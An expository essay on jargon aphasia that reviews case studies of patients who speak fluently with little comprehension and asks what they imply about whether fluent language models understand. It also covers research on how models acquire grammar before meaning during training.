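### Why speakers miss their own errors

Brother John always knew during a spell that something was badly wrong with his language, and sometimes he wept about it. But he could not tell which of his words were wrong, and he was surprised to learn afterwards that he used the same invented word, "tuware", in spell after spell. K.C. also realised that people had difficulty understanding him, but he had little awareness of what was wrong. A person can therefore be aware of a disorder without noticing particular errors. Dean and colleagues, in *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia*, found that a direct and an indirect measure of unawareness drew on different abilities, and they warned researchers not to treat the two as equivalent. Interviews and questionnaires are especially unreliable with jargon speakers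 because jargon speakers have to understand the questions and answer intelligibly.

Poor comprehension is the most obvious reason for missing an error. People check their speech partly by listening to it, and many researchers think speakers also check a silent version just before they speak. Someone who cannot understand other people may be unable to check their own words for the same reason. Marshall considers this likely for PK and for a patient whom Ellis, Miller and Sin described in 1983, both of whom had trouble understanding speech. Poor comprehension cannot explain why RMM did not react to her own words, because she understood other people's.

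Perhaps she could not speak and listen critically at the same time. Two case studies of other patients support this idea. Shuren and colleagues (1995), in *Attention and Anosognosia*, described a man with undifferentiated jargon and preserved comprehension who missed his errors when he had to speak and listen at once, but noticed more of them when he heard himself on tape. Maher, Rothi and Heilman (1994), in *Lack of Error Awareness in an Aphasic Patient*, studied a man who was unaware of his jargon although his comprehension was only mildly disturbed. He too noticed more errors in a recording than while speaking. His speech changed when the researchers delayed the sound of his voice, so he was hearing himself as he spoke.

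But the man also noticed more errors in a recording of the examiner than in a recording of himself. He was not speaking in either case, so the effort of speaking while listening for errors cannot explain the difference. The examiner's errors may have been easier to hear, or the man may have been less willing to find fault with his own speech. Maher and colleagues concluded that no single explanation covered all his results.

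Denial is the oldest of these explanations. Weinstein and others argued that some patients fail to acknowledge their errors to protect their emotional balance and sense of self. They could point to patients who spoke jargon mainly when discussing their own disabilities. Denial may play a part in such cases, but it does not explain RMM's case well. She wrote slowly and with great effort, and she noticed her written mistakes, complained about them and often crossed them out. If she had been protecting herself from knowing that she had lost her language, she would have had as much reason to ignore those mistakes as the ones in her speech. Marshall also cites evidence that awareness and mood are not necessarily linked.

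Marshall, Robson and colleagues (1998), in *Why Does Monitoring Fail in Jargon Aphasia*, tested another possibility, that the fault lies in word production. They began with four jargon speakers who seemed to understand speech well enough to catch their own errors but did not catch them. They then gave one of the four, CM, a series of tasks in which he said a word and immediately judged whether it was right. CM missed most of his errors when he named pictures but noticed many more when he repeated words after the researchers.

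In both tasks, CM had to speak and listen at the same time, and he could hear his own voice. The researchers thought the important difference was that naming a picture required him to get from a meaning to the sounds of a word, the step that had broken down, while repeating a word let him copy sounds he had just heard. They proposed that speakers normally detect errors through feedback within word production. The sounds a speaker is about to say activate the meaning they belong to, and a mismatch with the intended meaning signals an error. The speaker doesn't get this signal if the connection between meaning and sound is too weak.

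Repetition is also easier to judge, because the correct word is still fresh in the speaker's memory, and it may take less attention than naming. But CM's therapy gave the researchers a second reason to look for the fault in production. For six hours he practised judging the meanings of 40 words, for example by choosing related words from a written list. Afterwards he was no better at naming the pictures. He was better at recognising when he had named them wrongly, but almost only for the 40 words he had practised. A general improvement in listening or attention should have helped with the other words too. (The therapy had an unkind result, since it made CM more aware of errors that he still could not avoid, although he did not seem distressed by it.)

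Feedback within speech production does not replace listening to one's own speech. In a 2011 study that Marshall reviews, Sampson and Faroqi-Shah played masking noise to five jargon speakers so that they could not hear themselves. Four became worse at judging their own speech, so they must have been listening to it. Yet the speakers missed many errors even without the noise, and their comprehension scores did not predict how well they monitored themselves.

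### T.K. learns to hesitate

If speakers detect errors partly through word production, they should get better at noticing their mistakes as they get better at finding words. Eaton, Marshall and Pring (2011), in *Mechanisms of change in the evolution of jargon aphasia*, followed T.K., a man who began to speak jargon at 67 after his third stroke. They gave him the same tests of picture naming, reading aloud and word repetition eight times over 21 months, with 40 nouns and 40 verbs in each test. They counted an error as noticed if T.K. tried to correct it or refused to answer.

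| Task | Average correct out of 40, first four rounds | Average correct out of 40, last four rounds | Errors noticed, first four rounds | Errors noticed, last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming nouns | 5.8 | 15.8 | 8% | 23% |
| Naming verbs | 3.5 | 9.5 | 8% | 27% |
| Reading nouns | 22.5 | 36.3 | 24% | 66% |
| Reading verbs | 19.5 | 32.5 | 12% | 56% |
| Repeating nouns | 16.0 | 34.5 | 8% | 31% |
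| Repeating verbs | 23.8 | 32.5 | 5% | 32% |

T.K. tended to show more awareness of his errors in the rounds in which he got more words right, as the production account predicts. The correlation was statistically significant for every task except repeating verbs, and for reading nouns it reached 0.97. But there were only eight rounds, and two abilities that both improve over 21 months will correlate even if neither affects the other. T.K.'s comprehension also improved. He matched only 18 of 40 spoken words to the right pictures at first, but had a nearly perfect score by the end of the study. He also noticed most of his errors after he had said them aloud, when he could have heard them. Eaton and colleagues accepted that better listening and better word production could both have helped.

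T.K. became more aware of his errors, but when he spoke at length he conveyed no more than before. One month after his stroke, he described a drawing of a canal with words such as "Here it's a bark with a hole which is a talk", and he never paused for long or corrected himself. At 30 months, describing one of his own sketches, he paused or corrected himself 13 times in 100 words and produced only one invented word. But he repeated stock phrases such as "I can't do it" and used a narrower range of words than before. Eaton and colleagues suggested that he may have been avoiding words he expected to get wrong. Judging him only by how many words he invented would therefore have overstated his improvement.

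### Jargon and reasoning

Soon after his stroke, T.K. could name only 4 of 40 pictures, but he got 47 of 52 items right on a test of matching pictures by meaning. Eaton and colleagues took this score as a sign of a slight problem with meaning, though it shows that he knew far more than anyone could have gathered from his speech.

LR, who spoke a mixture of semantic jargon and invented words, did poorly on the same picture test. LR also could not match spoken or written words to pictures, or reliably answer simple yes-or-no questions. The researchers who treated LR concluded that LR's knowledge of meaning was impaired, not only the route from meaning to words.

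Problems with reasoning may also be more common in jargon speakers than the striking single cases suggest. Purcell and Sage (2018), in *Investigating the language, cognition and self-monitoring abilities of speakers with jargon output*, tested six people and found significant, previously unidentified cognitive problems in all of them, including difficulties with attention, problem solving and sequencing. The three who monitored their speech best were also comparatively good at telling speech sounds apart and repeating words. Purcell and Sage inferred that language ability contributes to self-monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with what Sampson and Faroqi-Shah found about comprehension, though the two studies measured different skills. Both samples are too small to settle the question, and only three of Purcell and Sage's participants could complete all the tests.

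Jargon alone therefore does not show whether a person can still think or understand language. GF and LR were both unintelligible, but tests that required no speech showed that GF understood almost every word she heard, while LR had trouble even with pictures.

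## What does a split between fluency and comprehension prove?

LR spoke jargon and could not reliably match words to pictures. Cases like this suggest an argument about machines:

1. People with jargon aphasia speak fluently.
2. Some of them do not comprehend language.
3. So fluent speech does not require current comprehension.
4. So a machine's fluency does not show that it understands.

The inference from the patients to the third line is valid, provided that the same person is fluent and uncomprehending at the same time. Even if such patients are rare, one is enough to disprove the claim that anything fluent also comprehends.

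It is harder to be sure that any patient comprehends nothing. Many jargon speakers comprehend a good deal, some of them only in writing. LR is a better example, but a patient who fails a comprehension test may still comprehend something. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that a person can speak fluently with very little comprehension.

The conclusion about machines does not follow as it stands. "Show" could mean "prove" or only "give evidence". A single counterexample rules out fluency as proof of understanding, but fluency could still be good evidence of it if exceptions were rare. The argument also moves from comprehension to understanding, which is broader. AM's speech was hard to follow, yet he clearly had the Queen's Jubilee in mind. Finally, every jargon speaker has a damaged brain, so someone could accept all the claims about the patients and still hold that fluency requires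 understanding in any undamaged system.

Jargon and the text of current language models are both fluent, but the models' text usually makes sense and jargon mostly doesn't. Jargon therefore can't serve as an example of sensible language without comprehension.

The split does support a more modest conclusion, that fluency alone can't prove a machine understands. Such a proof would depend on the rule that whatever is fluent must understand, which is false.

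### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. A dissociation does not by itself show that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind, because one may simply be harder than the other. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes a patient imagined by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, who could read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would propose a separate reading system for rare words on that evidence.

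The same could be true of jargon. Speech can be fluent even when many of its words are wrong, but wrong answers lower the score on a comprehension test. Perhaps a damaged language system can still produce fluent speech because that is easier than passing the test. The counterexample would still hold, but fluent speech might depend on some of the same machinery as comprehension.

A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. Davies illustrates its value with two patients who had memory disorders. H.M. could briefly hold a string of digits in mind but could not store new events. This fit the standard theory of the 1960s, that information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. K.F. could repeat only the first of two digits, but he learned new pairs of words normally. When Shallice first heard about K.F., he replied that this was theoretically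 impossible. Together, the two cases persuaded researchers that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store K.F. had lost.

Even two patients with opposite strengths may not show that speaking and comprehension depend on separate systems. Suppose that one person scores 90 on a speaking test and 70 on a comprehension test, and another scores 20 and 40. Each is stronger in a different skill, but the first does better on both tests, so one shared system with more damage in the second person could explain all four scores. Speaking might hold up under mild damage and then collapse, while comprehension declines steadily. To rule out this explanation, the first person must score higher than the second on speaking but lower on comprehension.

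Broca's aphasia is roughly the reverse of jargon aphasia, since people with it speak haltingly but often comprehend fairly well. Together, the two conditions give some reason to think that fluent speech and comprehension depend on partly different mechanisms. The argument about machines does not need that conclusion, because fluency without comprehension is enough to refute the rule that fluency requires comprehension.

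### Thinking without much language

Language comprehension can also fail while other kinds of understanding survive. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men could match most single words to pictures, but they could not tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". The researchers gave them arithmetic problems with a similar structure, in which the order of terms or position of brackets changes the answer.

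| Task | Maximum | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures | 66 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Matching spoken reversible sentences to pictures (guessing gives 50) | 100 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtracting in either order, as in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Dividing in either order, as in 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60 | 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
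| Problems that depend on brackets | 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Between them, the men made only seven mistakes of the kind where someone works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right and gets 24 instead of 6. They could also write a series of increasing numbers that stayed below a limit. S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical training, wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then raised the last digit before going back to adding decimal places.

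These results are strong evidence that an adult can calculate without using the grammar of sentences. They are weaker evidence that anyone can calculate without words, because all three men still understood many words. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that language and arithmetic might even share a mechanism for handling structure, and that the damage might have disconnected only language from it.

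In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) cite similar cases of people with severe aphasia who could plan, reason about causes, or work out what someone else believed. They also cite brain scans of healthy people, in which the areas that respond to language show little activity during arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. As evidence of the reverse pattern, they point to people with brain damage who reason poorly but have full command of language, and to people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome, whose language they describe as close to typical despite intellectual disability. They conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any kind of thinking tested so far.

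Studies of larger groups look less favourable to this view. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report from their earlier work that people with worse aphasia tended to do worse on complex reasoning tasks, including Raven's Matrices, a test of visual patterns. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* cites several case series in which people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, had the most trouble with numbers.

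Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain's systems for language and reasoning lie close together, so one injury often damages both. That explanation is plausible, and a correlation across a group does not refute the evidence from even one person who calculates well with very little language. But the correlation may also mean that language helps with hard problems without being essential to them. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further and argues that language creates thoughts. He draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, but he would need to explain how S.A., S.O. and P.R. did arithmetic.

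These cases are a reason to use the word "understands" more precisely when arguing about machines. Someone who had tested the three men only on reversible sentences would have badly underestimated what they understood.

### The woman with an isolated speech area

In 1968, Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described a woman who came closer than most jargon speakers to producing language with no meaning behind it. Carbon monoxide had destroyed much of the cortex on both sides of her brain but left the classical speech areas and the connection between them intact. According to Whitaker, in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*, she never started a conversation, did not answer questions, and gave no sign of understanding what people said to her.

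Yet she could repeat what she heard, and her pronunciation was normal. She used a few stock greetings. If someone began a proverb or a song, she would finish it. For example, when someone said "Ask me no questions", she answered "I'll tell you no lies". She also learned songs from the radio written after she fell ill.

This woman used the right words but seemed to have no message, whereas we can usually suspect that jargon speakers have a message behind their wrong words. Her habit of completing familiar phrases also looks more like a language model's basic task of continuing a text than anything K.C. did. But unlike current models, she could not answer questions.

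She is a weaker example of fluency. Clinicians now call her condition mixed transcortical aphasia, and *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes the speech of people with it as sparse and nonfluent apart from repetition. *Language as a Threat*, a more recent case report, describes a retired professor of mathematics with the same condition who understood almost nothing she heard and rarely spoke spontaneously, but could sing the words and melodies of familiar songs very well. Neither woman talked at length the way jargon speakers do.

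Geschwind (1974) concluded instead from the case that comprehension is not a single ability. His patient could recognise a familiar phrase well enough to finish it, but she failed other tests. Other patients with severe comprehension problems cannot move an arm or a leg on command, but they stand up when told to. It is therefore too simple to say that she had no comprehension, although she lacked the kind needed to hold a conversation.

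Researchers have also questioned whether the condition isolates a speech area. *Preserved repetition in thalamic afasia. A pathophysiological hypothesis* notes that some people can still repeat words after extensive damage that includes the classical speech areas. This weakens the anatomical explanation, but the woman's behaviour is still evidence that accurate repetition needs very little comprehension.

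### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Critics of dissociation arguments often point to artificial neural networks. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a small network to read 20 concrete words, such as "rope", and 20 abstract words, such as "loss". The network converted a word's letters into a pattern of meaning features, then that pattern into speech sounds. A direct pathway led from letters to meaning. A second, "clean-up" pathway corrected a rough pattern of features by moving it closer to the pattern for a known word.

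The researchers then removed connections at random, many times over, and counted how many words the network still read correctly.

| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from the letters into the direct pathway | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from the meaning features to the clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The scores cross. Two patients with these results would form a double dissociation, and a researcher might infer that the brain has one module for concrete words and another for abstract ones. The network had neither, because every word used both pathways. Plaut and Shallice had given concrete words more meaning features, so these words relied more on the clean-up pathway, while abstract words relied more on the direct one. (Real patients show both patterns. Most people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which someone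 may read "river" as "ocean", do better with concrete words, but a patient known as C.A.V. did better with abstract ones.)

This is a good objection to inferring modules from crossed deficits alone. Davies accepts it and says such inferences were never deductions. Researchers look for the best explanation of all the evidence, and separate modules are one candidate. Chater is more sceptical and thinks double dissociation is not a reliable general method for learning how the mind works, so each case has to be judged on its merits.

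The objection is compatible with the narrower claim that fluency can survive when comprehension has mostly gone. That claim is about what a person can do, so it would be true even if speaking and comprehending used all the same parts of the brain. But the objection does rule out a claim often added to the argument, that jargon reveals a language module that runs without meaning and that a language model copies this module.

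### Mixed and variable syndromes

Another worry is that the categories themselves may be unsound. Wilson and Fridriksson, in *Aphasia and aphasia recovery*, point out that many patients receive a different diagnosis if the clinician uses different tests, and that people with the same diagnosis can differ considerably. Many researchers now treat each patient as a point in a space of symptoms, with the traditional types as regions where patients tend to cluster. In one study that Wilson and Fridriksson describe, four underlying factors accounted for 79% of the variation in 27 measures of connected speech. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, state flatly that the subtypes of aphasia are not natural kinds, which are categories that exist whether or not anyone has defined them, such as the chemical elements.

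The contrast between Wernicke's and Broca's aphasia is also less clear than in textbooks, which describe the first as grammar without meaning and the second as meaning without grammar. Dick, Bates and colleagues (2001) argue in *Language Deficits, Localization, and Grammar* that all people with aphasia have trouble finding words, so nobody has shown a full double dissociation between grammar and vocabulary. They also reproduced a supposedly selective grammatical problem in healthy college students by distorting the speech the students heard, which suggests that strain on the whole system can look like damage to one part of it. The students struggled with sentences such as "It was the boy who the girl hit", much as people with aphasia do.

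This variability does not undermine an argument based on individual cases. LR would be a counterexample with any diagnosis or none. But the variability matters a great deal to the claim that a language model "has Wernicke's aphasia", because the label does not specify how much a person comprehends and so can hardly specify how much a model does.

### Learned with comprehension, kept without it

The most serious objection is that the patients became fluent before they lost comprehension. K.C. had spoken English for some seventy years before his stroke. He presumably learned it as children do, by connecting words with people, objects and events, and he understood it throughout his working life. His fluency may be left over from that comprehension. If so, jargon shows that fluency can outlast comprehension, but not whether anyone or anything could become fluent without it.

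Two abilities can be independent in an adult even if they did not develop independently. Varley and colleagues make this point about arithmetic. They accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics, even though adults can still calculate after losing much of their language.

The case of the woman with the isolated speech area is a partial reply, since she learned new songs when she no longer seemed to comprehend anything. But she already knew English, and learning a song, which is a fixed sequence, is very different from learning to compose new sentences.

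People with Williams syndrome acquire language with an intellectual disability that is present from birth, which suggests that a child can become fluent without typical reasoning. But their case isn't evidence of fluency without comprehension, because Fedorenko and colleagues describe their grasp of word meanings and sentence structure as intact.

No patient's case, then, answers the objection. A language model might, since it becomes fluent by training on text, but assuming that it comprehends nothing as it learns would beg the question. Researchers have to examine the model during training to find out whether it does. The text also came largely from people who understood what they were writing, so even if the model had no comprehension, its fluency would depend on theirs.

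### From patients to machines

Jargon aphasia shows that at least one kind of system, an injured human brain, can produce fluent language with very little comprehension, so fluency does not guarantee comprehension. Anyone who thinks that fluent machines must understand therefore needs a further reason, such as evidence that a model could not have learned to write so well without grasping what words mean. Such a reason may exist, and jargon aphasia does not rule it out.

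Most of what neuropsychologists infer from patients does not carry over to language models, because it depends on assumptions about human beings. Two of the assumptions Davies lists are that all healthy people share the same basic mental organisation and that damage removes parts of it without adding new ones. These assumptions let researchers learn about everyone's memory from H.M. and K.F. Neither applies to a language model, which did not start with a human mind and then lose part of it.

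Jargon aphasia therefore cannot show whether a particular model understands language. LR's test scores don't measure a model's comprehension, which has to be tested on that model. Writing nonsense doesn't show that a model lacks comprehension either, since GF's unintelligible speech did not show how much she understood.

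## Do language models become fluent before they make sense?

K.C. understood English long before he spoke jargon, so his case can't show whether fluency can develop before understanding. Researchers might find out from language models, because some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, which can be tested to see whether grammar or sense comes first. The idea of generating English from its statistics is much older than these models, and the earliest samples already looked a little like jargon.

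### Shannon's approximations to English

Claude Shannon, an American engineer, wanted to know how much information a telegraph or telephone line could carry. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) granted that messages often have meaning, but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He treated English as a series of symbols, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it, and produced samples to show how closely such a series could resemble English.

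When Claude Shannon chose each letter according to the two before it, he got invented words such as "grocid" and "pondenome", which could pass for the neologisms of jargon aphasia. He then chose whole words based only on how common they are, and got "representing and speedily is an good apt". Choosing each word by how often it follows the previous one gave something closer to English, including "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

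Shannon did this by hand. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word. Then he turned to another page, read until he came to the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He then looked for that new word on another page, and so on.

To see what the method can and can't do, suppose the whole text of a book is "The nurse fed the baby. The baby slept on the train. The train left the station." The word "the" occurs six times, and the other counts are as easy to make.

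| Word just written | What can come next, with its probability |
|---|---|
| the | baby 1/3, train 1/3, nurse 1/6, station 1/6 |
| nurse | fed 1 |
| fed, on, left | the 1 |
| baby | slept 1/2, end of sentence 1/2 |
| slept | on 1 |
| train | left 1/2, end of sentence 1/2 |
| station | end of sentence 1 |

Every sentence starts with "the", so the probability of "The nurse fed the baby" is 1/6 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/36. That of "The nurse fed the station" is 1/6 × 1 × 1 × 1/6 × 1, which is also 1/36. The method produces the senseless sentence as often as the sensible one because the choice of the last noun depends only on "the" and not on the verb. It can also produce "The train left the nurse fed the baby slept on the station", in which every pair of neighbouring words comes from the book.

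Using the previous two words would solve the problem with the nurse, since only "baby" follows "fed the" in this text. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples, and most of the triples will not occur in any book. Shannon stopped at pairs because going further would have taken an enormous amount of work. Language models use neural networks to compute the probabilities instead of counting.

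Nobody would say that Shannon's procedure comprehended English, yet by following word statistics it produced short stretches of well-formed text. He noticed that his samples usually held together for about twice as many words as the method took into account, and one run of ten words struck him as quite reasonable. But a reader notices that something is wrong before the end of the sentence, whereas some jargon speakers produce long, structurally sound sentences. Someone who thinks that real fluency has to be learned through comprehension could therefore say that Shannon's text isn't fluent enough to be a counterexample.

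### Why prediction favours grammar

A model in training receives a penalty for every token it predicts, equal to −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average penalty. If the model learns something that doubles the probability of the right token, the penalty falls by one bit each time that knowledge applies.

Suppose that learning a grammatical pattern doubles the probability a model gives to the right word in one case out of ten. This lowers its average prediction loss by 0.1 bits per word. Now suppose that learning a fact, such as the capital of a small country, makes the right word a hundred times as probable, but only once in a million words. This lowers the loss by about 6.6 bits for that word, but by only 0.0000066 bits per word on average. The grammatical pattern therefore reduces the average loss about 15,000 times as much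 as the fact does. These numbers are invented, but almost every sentence gives a model practice in word order and agreement, while very few mention any particular fact.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theory that models acquire skills in the order that best reduces the total penalty. It also cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. For example, language models learn the statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones, so early in training they go through something like Shannon's series.

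Keeping a story consistent is harder than making a verb agree with its subject, because the next word may depend on who entered the room three paragraphs ago, and the network needs enough capacity to keep track of that. We should therefore expect models to learn grammar first usually, but not always, since some facts are very common and some grammatical constructions are rare.

### Small models and simple stories

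In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) tested how much capacity a language model needs for grammar and for consistency. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical child of three or four would understand, and trained small networks on the stories. Each network then completed about 50 story openings, ten times each. GPT-4 gave the completions separate marks out of ten for grammar and for consistency with the opening.

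The networks differed in width, which is how many numbers represent each token, and in their number of layers, or successive steps of processing.

| Network | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 2 layers | 4.33 | 2.41 |
| Width 64, 12 layers | 6.19 | 4.75 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 7.25 | 7.20 |
| Width 256, 12 layers | 7.80 | 8.38 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 8.75 | 9.93 |

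The grader was probably stricter about grammar than about consistency, since even GPT-4's own stories got a lower mark for grammar. The larger networks' higher consistency scores therefore don't show that they were better at consistency than at grammar. The changes down each column are more informative. When the width doubled from 64 to 128, the grammar score rose by about one point and the consistency score by about two and a half. Grammar also stopped improving earlier in training than consistency did.

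In one of the openings, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder and gets stuck when it falls. A park ranger notices her and shouts. A network with about a million adjustable numbers, or parameters, continued the story by having the ranger ask what she is doing. Lucy then smiles and offers to help, and they go to the park, although they are already there. GPT-4 gave this completion 6 for grammar and 2 for consistency. The sentences are easy to read, but they don't fit the situation in the opening.

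However, no network in the table combined excellent grammar with a complete lack of sense. The networks that wrote the least consistent stories also made the most grammatical mistakes. The scores support the view that grammar develops ahead of sense, but not that it is complete before sense begins.

Eldan and Li also found that their small networks could write more sensibly than much larger ones trained on web text. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, continued a story about two friends sharing soup with the line "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter". In the continuation by a 28-million-parameter network trained on the simple stories, the girl finds the soup too bitter and the boy offers her bread and cheese. Both networks had learned by predicting the next token. Eldan and Li suspected that web text might be too varied for small models to learn well. If so, GPT-2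 XL wrote odd stories because it had too little capacity for its training text, and learning to predict words doesn't make such stories unavoidable.

### One model at different ages

In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) investigated which abilities make a model's internal activity resemble activity in the left side of the brain. They tested ten saved copies of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and had each continue short phrases. These are extracts from what the first five copies wrote after "Are you".

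| Tokens of training text | Extract |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | "The way with the way you a" |
| 3 billion | "He can be a part of a world, like a boy" |
| 5 billion | "He's a big stick maker" |
| 13 billion | "A few years ago when I was doing some consulting" |
| 30 billion | "This is a great way to keep the email conversation in the same place" |

The first extract resembles Shannon's text, in which words were chosen by frequency alone. The passages at 3 and 5 billion tokens are the closest thing here to semantic jargon. Their words are ordinary and many of their phrases are grammatical, but it is impossible to say what they are about. Their grammar was still unreliable, though. By 13 billion tokens the model was writing a fairly coherent reminiscence about work, so its jargon-like period was short. The main part of OLMo-2's training covered about 3.9 trillion tokens, so the model was writing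 well-formed prose within the first third of one per cent of it.

These extracts come from a single run, but Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also used a second model to rate the grammar of sentences in 50 texts from each copy. The ratings rose sharply between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Scores on tests of school mathematics, science and common sense followed different courses and kept improving afterwards. In French and Chinese, which made up little of the training text, the model learned grammar later and more slowly than in English. We would expect this if the order of learning depends on how often each pattern helps with prediction.

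In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through 34 stages of training on about 300 billion tokens. Their grammar tests mostly used pairs of sentences such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Six other tests covered areas such as science and physical and social common sense. One includes a question about what a woman is likely to do after she sits down at a piano.

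Average grammar scores levelled off after roughly 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the training. Scores on the other six tests began to rise later and were still rising when training ended. The three smallest models did no better than guessing on many of those six.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Untrained networks already did better than chance on the grammar tests, though not on the others, so a few points in the grammar scores do not reflect learning. The tests also differ in difficulty, and a model would learn to answer hard science questions late in training even if it had understood simple sentences from early on. Testing the form and the meaning of the same expression would be more convincing.

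### Learning "let alone"

Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested models on the form and meaning of "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". For form, they checked whether a model disfavours incorrect sentences such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone I couldn't lift a huge one". For meaning, they gave it the correct sentence, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", and compared two continuations, one saying that lifting the tiny rock is easier than lifting the huge one and the other saying that it is harder.

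A model could prefer "easier" just because tiny rocks usually are easier to lift. The researchers therefore measured the preference

*D* = log *p*("easier" continuation) − log *p*("harder" continuation)

and measured it again after replacing "let alone" with "or", which implies nothing about difficulty. The model passed if *D* was larger with "let alone". Other items reversed the rocks. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" is a strange thing to say, but it implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift, and a model that grasps the phrase should shift towards that conclusion.

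The models that the researchers followed through training consistently learned form before meaning. Their form scores levelled off early, as on other grammar tests, while their meaning scores rose later, along with scores on a test of world knowledge. Early in training, and in weaker models, answers often reflected what is usually true of the world rather than what the phrase implies.

The researchers tested 36 models, and those trained on about as much text as a person might encounter while growing up failed every test of meaning. English speakers learn what "let alone" means, so these models were not learning the way people do, and we can learn little about children from the order in which the models acquire form and meaning. Some models with fewer than 400 million parameters passed after training on much more text. Passing required a lot of text, but not a large model or any training beyond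 prediction.

Models' other abilities also develop in a more complicated order than grammar first, then sense. Liu and colleagues tested nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks and found that the models learned to do them in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The order was consistent only when the researchers used a fixed pass mark, rather than one relative to each model's best score. Copying came first. Finding a fact in a short passage and working out what a pronoun refers to came fairly early, before simple knowledge of the world, and multi-step arithmetic came near the end. A model midway through this sequence can follow some of what a passage says while knowing little about its subject, so there is no single answer to whether it "makes sense yet".

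### Fluent translations of something else

The meaning of a translation is easier to check than that of a story, because the original sentence determines what the translation should mean. In the late 2010s, neural networks were replacing older statistical systems, which assembled translations from words and phrases they had matched in existing translations. The two kinds of system failed in different ways.

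Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems on one type of German text and tested them on others. One neural system translated a film line meaning "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls", and another translated it as "Switches to paused". A statistical system produced "Schaue by dich around", which is barely English but shows the reader that something went wrong. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, also found that neural translations of unfamiliar kinds of text mostly read well but lost the meaning, while statistical translations mostly preserved it but read badly.

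That resembles the contrast between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, but the failure was rare on less extreme material. *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) tested 36 systems on talks in six languages and counted the translations that scored above a threshold for fluency but below one for preserving the meaning. Even the worst system, a neural one for Chinese, produced them less than 2% of the time, and the true figure was probably lower because the automatic measure tended to overrate fluency. They were consistently more common in neural systems than in statistical ones. One sentence about crows teaching their young came out as "I'm afraid I'm not going to have to go to bed". Further training on similar talks made such errors less frequent.

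Someone who read only the English would have no reason to doubt the sentence about going to bed. Jargon is different because a listener can tell that "the knife seems more strenuous" has gone wrong without knowing what the speaker was looking at. These translations show that text can be fluent without being relevant, and they are more likely to mislead a reader than obvious nonsense is.

### Formal and functional competence

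In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) proposed terms for the two abilities these studies compare. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and judging what other people think. They argued that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain, and that language models were surprisingly good at the first but uneven at the second.

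Formal competence includes parts of both fluency and comprehension. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) lists the meanings of words under it, along with sounds, word endings and syntax. By that standard, a person who calls a salad a "federation" has a formal problem, and so did GF, who could not find the sounds of words she understood. People with aphasia are evidence for separating formal from functional competence because many of them can still reason well despite badly damaged language. A model with good grammar and little knowledge of the world would have almost the opposite problem to GF's.

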